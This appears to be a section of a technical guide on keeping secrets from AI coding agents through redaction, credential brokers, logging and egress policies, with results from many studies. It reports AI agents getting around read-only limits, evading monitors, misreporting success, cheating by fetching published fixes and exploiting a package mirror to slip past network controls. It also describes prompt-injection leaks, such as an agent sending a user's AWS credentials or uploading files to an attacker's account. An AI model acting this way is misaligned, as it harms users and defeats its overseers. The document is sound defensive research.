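Redaction can also remove too much. If a filter replaces every file path with PATH, the model can't identify which file to edit. If it replaces a key with API_KEY, the model may treat the key as missing. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) presents a program that tries to hide private values without these side effects. The program runs on the developer's computer, between the agent's program and the model provider.

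SlotGuard first looks for sensitive values. Fixed rules cover paths, email addresses, branch names and credentials, including credentials inside shell commands. The rule for shell commands came from a real case, in which Xia and Park checked logs from agent sessions and found an Azure key in a list of running processes, as the fallback value in a command. A scanner that looks only for simple assignments, such as a name followed by a key, would easily miss it. A small local model can also suggest names that no rule describes, such as a customer's.

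SlotGuard replaces the private parts of a path with typed slots, which are labels that give the kind of value:

```
before:  /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf
after:   [REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf
```

The model can still see that the file is a PDF in a folder called "legal", but not the names of the user, the company or the employee.

SlotGuard replaces a secret with a random value in the same format. If the generator is equally likely to pick any value in that format, the replacement reveals only the secret's format, though the surrounding text can still give clues about the secret.

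SlotGuard uses a session table to link each replacement to its original, so a value keeps the same replacement throughout the session. It also records which fragments and altered forms belong to which value, so it can recognise them in later output. When the model requests a tool call, SlotGuard checks the call's replacements against the table and restores the real values just before the tool runs. It doesn't write the real values back into the text that goes to the provider.

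### How well SlotGuard worked

Xia and Park planted 852 fake credentials in 200 artificial sessions. SlotGuard, which uses realistic substitutes and keeps a record of fragments across the session, leaked none. Typed placeholders, which replace a secret with a label naming its category, leaked 23.5%, and so did realistic substitutes when the researchers switched off the record of fragments. In both cases, the leaked credentials were the 200 that appeared in separate pieces. Tracking fragments therefore prevented the leaks, while the realistic format helps the agent do its work.

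SlotGuard also hid all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive in a separate set of 9,229 paths and related text. The researchers then gave four models 200 artificial tasks under each form of redaction.

| Model | SlotGuard | Typed placeholders | Generic labels | No redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 21.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 20.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
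| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 31.5% | 2.5% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

With generic labels, each model completed only 5 of the 200 tasks. In a second test, the models had to pick the right file in 160 tasks based on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. They succeeded in 87.5% to 95.0% of these tasks with SlotGuard, 26.9% to 36.9% with typed placeholders and none with generic labels. This test adds less evidence than the number of tasks would suggest, because the 160 tasks are four versions of 40 file references and the models didn't carry out the original office tasks.

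Hidden paths contribute heavily to the failures with generic labels. In a smaller test with 12 tasks and a small model, SlotGuard completed 83.3%. Removing either the readable path endings or the realistic secrets lowered the success rate to 50%. A team that only wants to hide credentials can leave paths unredacted, and its agent would probably fail far fewer tasks than the 2.5% figure implies.

Rewriting takes about 14 microseconds per step, which is negligible next to a model call. The optional local model takes about 742 milliseconds. On 30 test file names, it raised the share of sensitive names found from 40% to 100%, but also flagged some harmless ones.

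### Where SlotGuard's protection ends

The perfect score on credentials applies to secrets that the researchers planted. A secret that neither the rules nor the local model detects stays visible, and Xia and Park don't know how often that happens in real sessions. They also didn't test whether a capable attacker could reconstruct hidden values from the remaining text. In a set of 24 difficult inputs, the prototype failed to block one path, which led to the administrator's private SSH key.

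SlotGuard is also designed to protect against a model provider that answers correctly but may keep what it receives. The design assumes that the developer's computer, including its tools and files, can be trusted. The malicious package in the running example breaks that assumption. When SlotGuard restores the registry token so that npm can use it, the installation script can read the token, as it could without SlotGuard.

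Xia and Park add that SlotGuard can't stop theft through prompt injection. An injected instruction might get the agent to send the substitute to an attacker's server. If SlotGuard restored the real value for that command, the attacker would get the secret even though the model had never seen it. A credential broker avoids this by binding each credential to a destination, and its placeholders already keep the real value out of the model's context. For a team with a broker, SlotGuard would mainly be useful for hiding paths, names, and secrets that nobody has moved to the broker.

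### What a log should keep

Logs need different information from the model's context, because their readers want to know later who used which credential and for what. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies, signed URLs and secrets in web addresses. They would keep the connector's identifier, the policy decision and the identifiers that link related records. A broker could record the push in the running example like this:

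| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 UTC, December 4, 2026 |
| Sandbox | sandbox-118 |
| Credential identifier | github-billing-write |
| Operation | Push commit 9e4d1c to branch fix-test of acme/billing on github.com |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 12 |
| Result | Success, request 5ab2 |

The record omits the request body, which for a push contains source code. It includes both the credential's identifier and the destination because an investigator can't tell from the destination alone whether the proxy sent a key, as the flaw in Docker's approvals showed.

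A company can enforce such a list centrally with OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives records and forwards them to storage. The Collector can delete every field that isn't on the list, according to OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data*.

Traces are riskier than ordinary logs because they can include everything the model reads. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against recording instructions, user messages, model outputs, or tool arguments and results unless the user opts in. If a company needs sensitive content in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it separately and putting only a reference in the trace, so that fewer people can open the content.

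OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that these conventions have moved to a new repository. They were still in development at the time, so the details may change. OpenTelemetry's rules for web requests are more settled. Monitoring tools must not record request or response bodies by default, and should record only the headers a developer has named.

### Debug modes and crash reports

When a company turns on Claude Code's telemetry, it records durations, model names and tool names by default, but not what the agent reads or writes, according to Anthropic. Security teams usually also want to see which commands the agent ran, and for that they have to enable another setting, which Anthropic includes in its example configuration for security monitoring. The log then contains each command in full, including any password the model wrote into it. Anthropic warns about this and leaves it to the company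 to filter the log in its monitoring system.

Another setting records complete requests to the model, so a token that the agent printed early in a task would appear in many later records. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own files, so a hostile repository can't turn it on.

Brokers and secret stores have debug modes too. Vault, HashiCorp's secret store, normally hashes sensitive values in its audit log, but HashiCorp's *Vault Audit Log 3 methods to un Hash* describes an option that writes them in plain text. Operators can easily turn on such an option during an outage and forget about it, so they could give it a time limit and send its output to a separate file that few people can read.

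A crash report can contain a program's environment variables, its last request or a copy of its memory. The program may write the report after its normal redaction code has stopped working, and some programs send reports to their developer automatically. The broker's reports are the most dangerous, because a copy of its memory could include every credential in use. The safest course is to stop the broker from saving copies of its memory and to limit its reports to the type of error and its location in the code, leaving out the error message and the values of variables. Reports from the sandbox are less dangerous if the sandbox holds only placeholders.

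### Investigating without the secret

Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, points out that removing data from logs makes investigations harder. Suppose a token turns up in a public repository and the company wants to know which sandboxes used it. Searching the logs won't help unless they contain the token or something derived from it.

The simplest solution is to log an identifier that the issuer or broker assigns to each token. The identifier gives no access, so it can safely appear in many places. But an investigator who finds a token in a public file needs to know its identifier, and the token string alone may not reveal it.

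If the log replaces each token with its hash, an investigator can hash a leaked token and search for the result. An ordinary hash is safe enough for a long random token but not for a short or predictable secret. OpenTelemetry warns that people can reverse hashes when there are few possible values. For a four-digit PIN, an attacker can hash all 10,000 possibilities and compare them with the log. A keyed hash, such as the HMAC function used in macaroons, prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the key.

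According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault's log contains complete requests and responses, but Vault replaces most text values with keyed hashes. An investigator can submit a known secret to Vault and search the log for the hash it returns. Vault hashes only text, so a PIN sent as a number could appear unhashed in the log. Anyone who can request hashes can also test guesses at a secret, so the company should restrict that function as carefully as the log itself.

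A keyed hash can confirm a guess about the exact text of redacted content, but it can't recover content that nobody kept. If a hijacked agent pushes confidential files, investigators can use the commit identifier in the log to find them, provided the repository still has the commit. If the agent posts the data in a comment and later deletes the comment, investigators may have only the hash. For operations like this, a company may keep the content for a limited time in a store that only investigators can open. A leak from that store would be serious, so it makes sense to keep only what the other records can't reconstruct.

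An investigation also depends on a complete log. By default, Claude Code discards telemetry it can't deliver and keeps running without showing an error. It also loses unsent records if it stops abruptly. The broker's log is a better record of credential use because the broker runs outside the sandbox and can refuse to add a credential if it can't write the record first.

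## What does control of outgoing traffic add?

A credential broker protects only the credentials it holds. In the running example, the agent still has to read the company's source code, and its tests may load customer records. The sandbox may contain a secret that nobody has moved to the broker, such as a password in an old settings file. A malicious package can send any of these to an attacker's server without using a credential. As Anthropic warns, any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. An egress policy limits where the sandbox can send that data.

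In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told it to send the colleague's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. It concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation: file rules that hide the credentials and an egress policy that blocks the request.

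### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that network limits and file limits each fail without the other. A hijacked agent with no network limits can send out any file it can read, and if it has no file limits, it can escape the sandbox and get network access that way. For instance, a script that can write anywhere could change a startup file that the developer's own terminal later runs outside the sandbox.

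Claude Code lets users turn off file isolation and keep the network limits, but Anthropic warns that commands could then widen their own access. A repository's settings can't turn off file isolation. Even inside the project folder, the sandbox blocks changes to files that other programs may run automatically, such as git hooks and editor settings. The list of blocked files has to be kept up to date. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which presents a system for confining hijacked coding agents, has similar rules and warns that they don't protect against a tool that runs an unlisted file.

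### Building the policy in layers

The first layer removes every direct route out of the sandbox, so a script can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the environment variables that point to it. A credential broker also needs this layer. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict policies, enforces it with a firewall rule that also covers any processes the agent's commands start. Before each run, its software tries to bypass the proxy and discards the sandbox if a required check fails. Operators could use the same kind of check on their own sandboxes.

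Next, the proxy refuses every destination that the policy doesn't list, unless a user or a model approves an exception. In an interactive session, Claude Code can ask the user about a new domain, and approval lasts for the rest of the session. In its automatic mode, Claude names the hosts that a command needs, and a separate model reviews them with the command. That approval lasts only until the command ends, but the reviewing model can still make a mistake. A stricter setting refuses all unlisted hosts without asking anyone.

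The policy also has to control name lookup. Before connecting to a domain, a program normally looks up its numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup can itself carry data out, because it may reach a server run by the domain's owner. Claude Code's sandbox blocks UDP, the protocol that most lookups use, and its proxy looks up a name only after checking it against the list.

An allowed hostname can also resolve to a forbidden address. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a framework for testing coding agents without letting them tamper with their scores. Its proxy rejects an allowed hostname that resolves to an internal address. Claude Code's proxy refuses hostnames that resolve only to local addresses. These include the address from which cloud machines get temporary credentials, which was one of ChainDrop's targets. Claude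 Code's proxy skips this check when a corporate proxy does the lookup.

The list of allowed hosts should contain only those the task needs. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a choice, for the hosted version of Codex, between an empty list, a preset list for common dependencies and unrestricted access. The preset is convenient but may include many services that a particular task never uses.

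The last layer limits what a request can do at an allowed host. Codex can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, methods that normally only read. But a GET request can carry data in its web address, and the server can store that data. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every request as outgoing data. It cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki.

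Rules on paths can narrow this further, and a proxy can search the body of a request for known secrets. But such a search finds only careless or word-for-word leaks, according to *Names Are Not Objects*. The two attacks that still succeeded against the paper's system encoded the secret and sent it to a permitted destination.

### What the proxy can read

How specific the rules can be depends on where the check happens:

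| Where the check happens | What it can read in an HTTPS request |
|---|---|
| In the operating system | Numeric address and port |
| In a proxy that leaves the encryption intact | Hostname and port |
| In a proxy that opens the encryption | Hostname, method, path, headers and body |

Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that the operating system can't distinguish a package download from data theft, because both appear as a connection to an address on port 443. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can distinguish a package registry from an unknown server, but not a download from an upload to the same registry. Claude Code's proxy works this way by default. Docker warns that some techniques can also route forbidden traffic through an allowed domain.

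A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply rules to request methods, paths and bodies, but some programs reject its certificate, just as they reject a credential broker's. The proxy also handles all of this traffic unencrypted, so a flaw in it could expose more. For connections that don't use HTTP, AgentBouncer's proxy can identify only the host and port.

### An allowed domain opens the whole service

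SplitBench's proxy checks where a connection goes but not what it carries. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed domain therefore gives the agent access to the whole service. If outsiders can open accounts on that service, an attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to send the company's files to the attacker's account. In an experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the intended policy allowed an agent to send public results but not a secret to one service. The rule enforcing the policy checked only the destination, so it couldn't distinguish the secret from the results.

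An outside report to Anthropic described such a leak in Claude Cowork, which has to contact api.anthropic.com to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because it went to an allowed domain. Hiding the user's credentials did not prevent the leak, because the upload used the attacker's key.

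Anthropic now suggests treating each allowed domain as a "capability grant" that covers every function the domain offers. Its fix is a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. The proxy must decrypt traffic to check the token, and it must run beside the agent because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

SplitBench closes the gap for one service, the model provider. A relay adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them to the provider. By default, it forwards only inference requests, meaning those for the model to generate a reply. Providers also offer file storage, which one test run could use to leave files for another if they share an account. Providers' web search and code execution services send traffic from the provider's own computers, so it never passes through SplitBench's proxy. Similarly, Claude Code's web-fetching tool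 runs on the developer's computer but follows separate permission rules instead of the sandbox's domain list.

A package mirror, a server that supplies copies of published packages, can create the same kind of gap. Houlamy and colleagues describe OpenAI's internal security tests, in which agents were allowed to use a mirror called Artifactory. Agents first used the mirror's shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between runs. Later, agents exploited flaws in the mirror to get around the network controls. OpenAI disclosed this second incident in July 2026. Restricting which destinations agents could reach would not have prevented either incident, because the mirror was a permitted destination.

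SplitBench's attack tests provide little evidence about its network controls, because the researchers told the attacking model not to attack the proxy or relay, or post data to outside services. They reviewed the proxy and relay code separately.

The filter itself can also fail. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let agents send data outside approved networks. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well in its products, but the proxy it had written itself failed.

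### Rules for each request and each phase

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) needed finer network rules to stop agents from cheating. They trained groups of agents on tasks that included fixing bugs in public software, and some agents looked up the published fix. After the researchers removed the fix from the repositories' history, agents fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit. The researchers couldn't always cut off the network, because setup required copying repositories and installing packages.

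The proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic and checks each request against an ordered list of rules on host, path and method. It refuses any request that no rule allows and gives the reason immediately, so tools don't hang. In audit mode, it only logs what it would have refused, so an operator can test a policy before enforcing it.

The order of the rules matters because an agent can also get the answer from a package registry. The public Go registry, for example, serves later versions of the repository that the agent is supposed to fix. Zarov and colleagues therefore put rules that block the repository and its copies before the general rule that allows the registry. An operator worried about theft could block uploads to a registry in the same way.

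The policy can also change during a task. Setup runs under one set of rules, and the software switches to another before the agent's first command. The switch finishes only after the proxy has closed every connection made under the old rules. Otherwise, a script could keep using a connection it opened during setup.

The hosted version of Codex has a simpler division between setup and the agent's work. According to OpenAI, setup can use the network to install dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default. The developer's secrets are available only during setup. Removing them before the model starts work helps against prompt injection, but less against the malicious package, because its installation script runs during setup, when it may be able to read a secret and send it out.

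### Separating package installation from the push

*Names Are Not Objects* recommends that no part of a system hold both sensitive data and a way out. In the running example, the developer could apply this by dividing the task into three phases:

| Phase | Connections allowed | What the malicious package can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Downloads from the company's package mirror | Plant files or leave a process running |
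| Editing and testing | Requests to the model only | Read the source code and test data, and change the project |
| Push | One push to the task's branch and one pull request, through the broker | Have its earlier changes included in the commit |

During installation, the sandbox contains the project's list of dependencies but not its source code or customer data. The mirror holds the public packages and the private one, and allows only downloads. It should serve only a prepared set of packages, because if it looked up missing ones on the public registry, a script could send out small amounts of data in the names it requested. The mirror also needs prompt security updates and must not share its credentials with the sandbox, as the Artifactory case shows.

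The developer then adds the source code and test data and closes the connection to the mirror. If the agent's program runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs no network access in this phase. The malicious package can read everything when the tests load it, but it can't contact the attacker's server. It might still influence what the agent sends to the model, which is one reason to restrict that connection to inference.

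When the tests pass, the developer stops the sandbox and copies the changed source files into a fresh one for the push. SplitBench uses a similar step before grading, so no process the agent started carries over. The copy should leave out git hooks and other files that could run automatically.

The package could still hide customer data in a source file. The attacker can't read the commit if the repository is private, but a public repository would expose the data as soon as the push succeeded. Someone would have to inspect the changes before the push, because a pull request review would come too late. And if the agent needs another package partway through its work, the developer has to repeat the installation in a separate sandbox.

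### Asking a model to judge each request

Fixed rules require someone to predict what a task will need. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer instead uses a language model to judge unfamiliar actions as they occur. It intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, before they take effect. For web traffic, the model receives the request's method, address and body, along with the developer's task, the current command and the agent's stated reason for the command. The model then weighs how necessary the request is against how safe it appears.

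Fixed rules and stored decisions handle almost everything else. On average, the judging model made only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions in each task.

The researchers made 340 attacks by combining 85 attack goals with four delivery methods, including prompt injections and malicious code in the repository. The agent meanwhile worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues.

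| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed rules on commands (AgentSpec) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| A monitor that reacts afterwards (AgentSentinel) | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without the judging model | 0% | 8.2% |

The task figures come from a set of 85 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Many of the attacks tried to damage files and did not involve outgoing traffic. Of the 100 that used the network, AgentSentinel classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32, and AgentBouncer in two. AgentSentinel can't read the web address or body of a request, so this gap supports decrypting traffic to inspect it, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

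The fixed rules in the last row failed mainly because they stopped the agent from writing to its own project. That result is little evidence that a fixed list of network destinations would make an agent useless.

AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model costs to each task. Its judging model can be manipulated because it reads the task description, which may contain a prompt injection. Attacks that placed text in the description succeeded in 14.1% of cases, twice the rate of other attacks, though mostly when the action wasn't clearly harmful.

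Data can also get out through stored approvals. After the model approves a read-only web request, it can extend that approval to every address that begins the same way. A later GET request could then carry data in its address without another review.

### Rules based on what a command has read

Kim, Trampert and colleagues take into account what data a command has already read. They argue that fetching a public web page is usually harmless unless the address contains something confidential. Their system, FLOWSH, runs the agent's commands and records which files each command opens and which sites it contacts. Every file and site has a label that specifies who may read its data and whether its source is trusted. The people and sites that may receive a command's output are those that may read all of its inputs:

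```
readers(output) = readers(context) ∩ readers(file 1) ∩ readers(file 2) ∩ ...
```

If Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may receive a result based on both. FLOWSH stores the labels with the files, so the restriction still applies if one command copies confidential data and a later command tries to send the copy.

The proxy checks the label before it forwards each request, because nobody can take data back after it leaves. In the researchers' tests, it allowed a request if the destination was a permitted reader or if all the inputs came from trusted sources.

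Kim, Trampert and colleagues ran 17 office and software tasks three times each, along with 19 prompt injection attacks. They also used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They assumed the worst about the model: once the injected text reached it, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. These are the results when nobody was available to approve exceptions:

| Defence | Attack runs that succeeded | Office and software tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
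|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Fixed lists of domains and files | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The three attacks that got past the fixed lists all changed an editor's settings file, so the lists blocked every attempt in these runs to send data out. But those attempts sent data to the attacker's own server, which wasn't on the lists, so the test didn't cover theft through an account at an allowed service.

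FLOWSH had trouble mainly with tasks that combined untrusted text and confidential data, completing only 6 of 27 such runs but all 24 of the other office and software runs. With an approver who never made a mistake, completion rose to 88.2% on the office and software tasks and 67.8% on Terminal-Bench. FLOWSH then needed about one approval per completed office or software task and fewer than one for every two Terminal-Bench tasks. Real approvers would miss some attacks, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

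Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer than without restrictions. FLOWSH also ends every process when the command that started it finishes, so servers can't run in the background. This limitation caused 21 of FLOWSH's 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs in the tests with an approver.

FLOWSH doesn't close the gap at allowed services, because it gives all of GitHub one label and can't distinguish the company's repository from an attacker's. The FLOWSH paper suggests also considering which credential a request uses. A broker could supply that information, since it has a record of which repository each of its credentials covers.

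The policy also depends on correct labels. In the tests, FLOWSH treated package registries as trusted sources, which would be a mistake in the running example. If the company's source code were also labelled as trusted, the malicious package could send it anywhere, because the policy allows any request based entirely on trusted inputs. Labelling the registry as untrusted would prevent this, but the agent would then need approval for more of its ordinary requests after reading or running a downloaded package.

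## Can agents still do their work under these limits?

A rule that stops a malicious package from installing software or contacting a server can also stop an agent that needs to do the same for its task. *Permission Denied*, published in August 2026, measured how much less work agents get done under such rules. The researchers tested 12 pairings of a model with an agent program, such as GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for 9,612 runs in all.

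### What the restrictions cost

At the open level, the agent has administrator rights and can reach any site. The middle level removes the administrator rights. The strict level also makes most of the file system read-only and sends all traffic through a proxy that allows 205 domains. The researchers adapted this list from the default one for Claude Code on the web and added no domains for particular tasks. Nobody told the agents about the rules, so they saw only ordinary errors, such as a web request that returned "403".

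This benchmark records task success, cost and blocked actions. Unlike some benchmarks, it doesn't score how well an agent obeys stated rules, because the system enforces them whatever the agent does.

| Model | Success, open | Success, middle | Success, strict | Change in cost, open to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
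| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Average of all 12 | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | +41% |

Most of the loss comes from removing administrator rights. The domain list and the read-only files together account for only two more points on average. Many of the tasks assume that the agent can install system software, so a team that installs its tools before the agent starts would probably lose less.

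However, the list of allowed domains is broad, including GitHub and every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage. The study measured how the restrictions affected task completion, but didn't test which attacks they would stop. A list strict enough to keep an attacker from sending stolen data to their own account on an allowed service would probably cause agents to fail more tasks.

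### Impossible tasks and failures to adapt

The strict policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. Six require the agent to put files in places that are now read-only, and one needs a file from a site the policy doesn't allow. The researchers showed that the other 82 can still be solved under the policy. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50, and the researchers wrote new ones for the other 32. They also corrected five graders that rejected valid work, for example by looking for a program only where an administrator would install it.

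With the impossible tasks removed and the graders corrected, the average loss in success rate falls from about 14 percentage points to 7.4. Most of that loss comes from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, success went from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. A team can therefore predict trouble by running its usual installation, build and tests in the sandbox without an agent. If these fail, an agent will probably struggle too.

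Agents rarely gave up under the strict policy, and the share of runs that stopped early barely changed. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share with wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Some agents adapted well but cost more to run. In 100 strict runs of one compilation task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded about as often as before, but the median cost nearly tripled, mostly because it had to build its tools another way.

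### What agents do after a refusal

After a refusal, an agent can stop and report the problem, try again, look for a permitted route or attempt a forbidden one. In *Permission Denied*, a third of the strict runs with complete records included at least one blocked action. Nine in ten blocked actions were network requests, and about 62% of those went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Some of these repeat requests were probably automatic retries by package managers.

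*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on repair tasks with obstacles that only a person could remove, such as a source folder the agent did not have permission to change. The agents had seen enough to recognise the obstacle after about seven or eight steps, but then made 39 more tool calls on average. In 34.0% of runs, they continued until they reached a limit on the run, usually 80 steps.

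The researchers then gave the agent a tool for asking a person for help and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests, such as attempts to read protected credentials or disable tests, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. In ten runs, the agent asked for help with a temporary fault that retrying would have cleared. More than a third of the help requests did not fully describe what the agent had changed and tested, so the request form should ask for both.

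Other estimates of unsafe behaviour are much higher. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), three models met a simulated read-only file with no explanation, and each tried to get around the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. An agent could reasonably mistake such an error for a faulty setting. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of 2,000 runs with ordinary errors, and the agents left about half of it out of their reports. The paper's definition of unsafe behaviour is broad and includes unsupported claims and overly wide searches.

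These experiments put an obstacle in every run. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Strict limits could raise these rates by making obstacles more common, which is a good reason to write refusal messages carefully.

### What a refusal should contain

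A written rule can greatly reduce how often models try to get around a restriction. When Lim and Neo added a rule against changing read-only files, two of the models stopped trying, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 runs.

Explaining each refusal also helps agents recover. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested one model on 70 attack cases. When the refusal message named the failed condition, the agent still completed the user's task after 50% of first refusals, compared with 32.5% when the message only reported a denial. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a smaller effect. With an explanation, agents met the missing requirement and successfully repeated 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5% without one. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which may be due to chance.

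Suggesting an alternative is riskier. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, found that when a refusal came with a hint about another way to continue, seven of nine models completed the forbidden action in 46% to 100% of runs, up from 3% to 30%. The hints were ordinary troubleshooting advice that led to the same forbidden result. A refusal should therefore suggest a different result that the developer would accept. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approved staging repository served this purpose. For the running example, a refusal could look like this:

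```
status:     denied by policy
rule:       no pushes to main
permitted:  push to fix-test
otherwise:  ask the developer
```

The broker still has to block every route to the forbidden result. When Lian and colleagues removed the hints from refusals and blocked other routes to the forbidden result, no forbidden action succeeded in their tests. Agents recovered from genuine faults almost as often as before (82% versus 83%).

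Written rules alone are weaker than enforced limits and can also lower agents' performance. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a one-page rules file with several coding agents. One rule conflicted with some of the tasks, and Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In a separate part of the study, agents working behind an enforcing filter attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked every attempt.

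### When to ask a person

A sandbox can save developers work by letting the agent run commands without asking for permission. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code.

The reduction in permission prompts that Anthropic reports means people were interrupted less often, but it doesn't show that fewer harmful actions occurred. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the reduction, and turning off all prompts would also end the interruptions without making anything safer. Whether commands are safe to run without a prompt depends on the sandbox's settings, and Claude Code's defaults leave credential files readable.

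Fewer approval prompts may improve safety by reducing approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

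*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may come from habit or time pressure rather than trust. A tool therefore shouldn't automatically turn frequent approvals into a standing permission.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo mistakes. A person's attention is best spent on actions that are hard to undo or that extend the agent's access. In the running example, the developer could divide them like this:

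| Decision | Actions |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Edit files, run tests, download approved packages, push to the task's branch, open a pull request |
| Ask a person | Publish a package, delete remote data, send a credential to a new destination, widen a token's scope |
| Never allow | Push directly to the main branch, read the broker's stored keys, change the broker's rules |

### The work of keeping the system running

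A project in several languages may need several settings to make every build tool trust the broker's certificate, because Java and Node.js, for example, often keep their own lists of trusted authorities. When the certificate expires, all the project's builds can fail at once.

Someone also has to keep each service's credential and broker settings up to date, and a small mistake can break the connection, as it did for Corvic's FRED connector.

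When the broker is down, the safe response is to pause the affected work, but a team with a deadline may be tempted to put a real token in the sandbox. A package mirror that doesn't depend on the broker would let agents keep building and testing, so only pushes and pull requests would have to wait.

Blocked builds can be hard to diagnose. The proxy in *Permission Denied* returned a 403 with no explanation, and a package registry might return the same code when a token lacks permission. A proxy's response should identify the proxy, state the rule that blocked the request, and include a log reference. A blocked site doesn't always require a new exception. The reference solutions for the 89 tasks used 30 outside domains, and only nine were on the allowlist, but the missing domains alone made just one task impossible. For the rest, an allowed site had an equivalent file or package.

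Setup mistakes can also go unnoticed. Anthropic offers a separate program that runs all of Claude Code inside a sandbox. If the program's usual settings file is missing, it still starts with restrictive defaults, and Anthropic warns users that a clean start doesn't prove their settings loaded. On Linux, permission to write to a folder takes effect only if the folder already exists, so users may need to create folders first when they set up a new environment.

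Careless redaction can make most tasks fail. Single-use checks are a smaller problem because they add well under a tenth of a second of delay.

### An order of adoption for a small team

A small team can't introduce all of these measures at once, so it makes sense to start with those that take little effort and limit the worst damage, and leave those that need the most maintenance or attention until later.

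1. **Reduce what the credentials permit.** Give the agent a short-lived token for one repository, and remove any cloud or publishing credentials it doesn't need. This requires little new software and limits the damage if a later control fails.
2. **Protect the main branch and releases.** Require a colleague's review before a merge and a person's approval before a release. The code host can enforce these rules even if an attacker controls the sandbox.
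3. **Isolate the whole agent program.** Use a container, virtual machine or hosted sandbox, and keep the developer's home directory out of it. Anthropic considers Claude Code's built-in sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work, because it covers only shell commands. Run the ordinary build there first to find problems that have nothing to do with the agent.
4. **Move credentials to an existing broker, one service at a time.** Start with the code host, because the agent needs to write to it. A hosted service saves the team from maintaining its own broker. For each credential, check that a permitted request works and that the broker doesn't send the credential to any other host.
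5. **Restrict outgoing traffic.** Record what normal builds contact before blocking anything, so that the list reflects real needs. This step protects the source code and any secrets that the broker doesn't hold.
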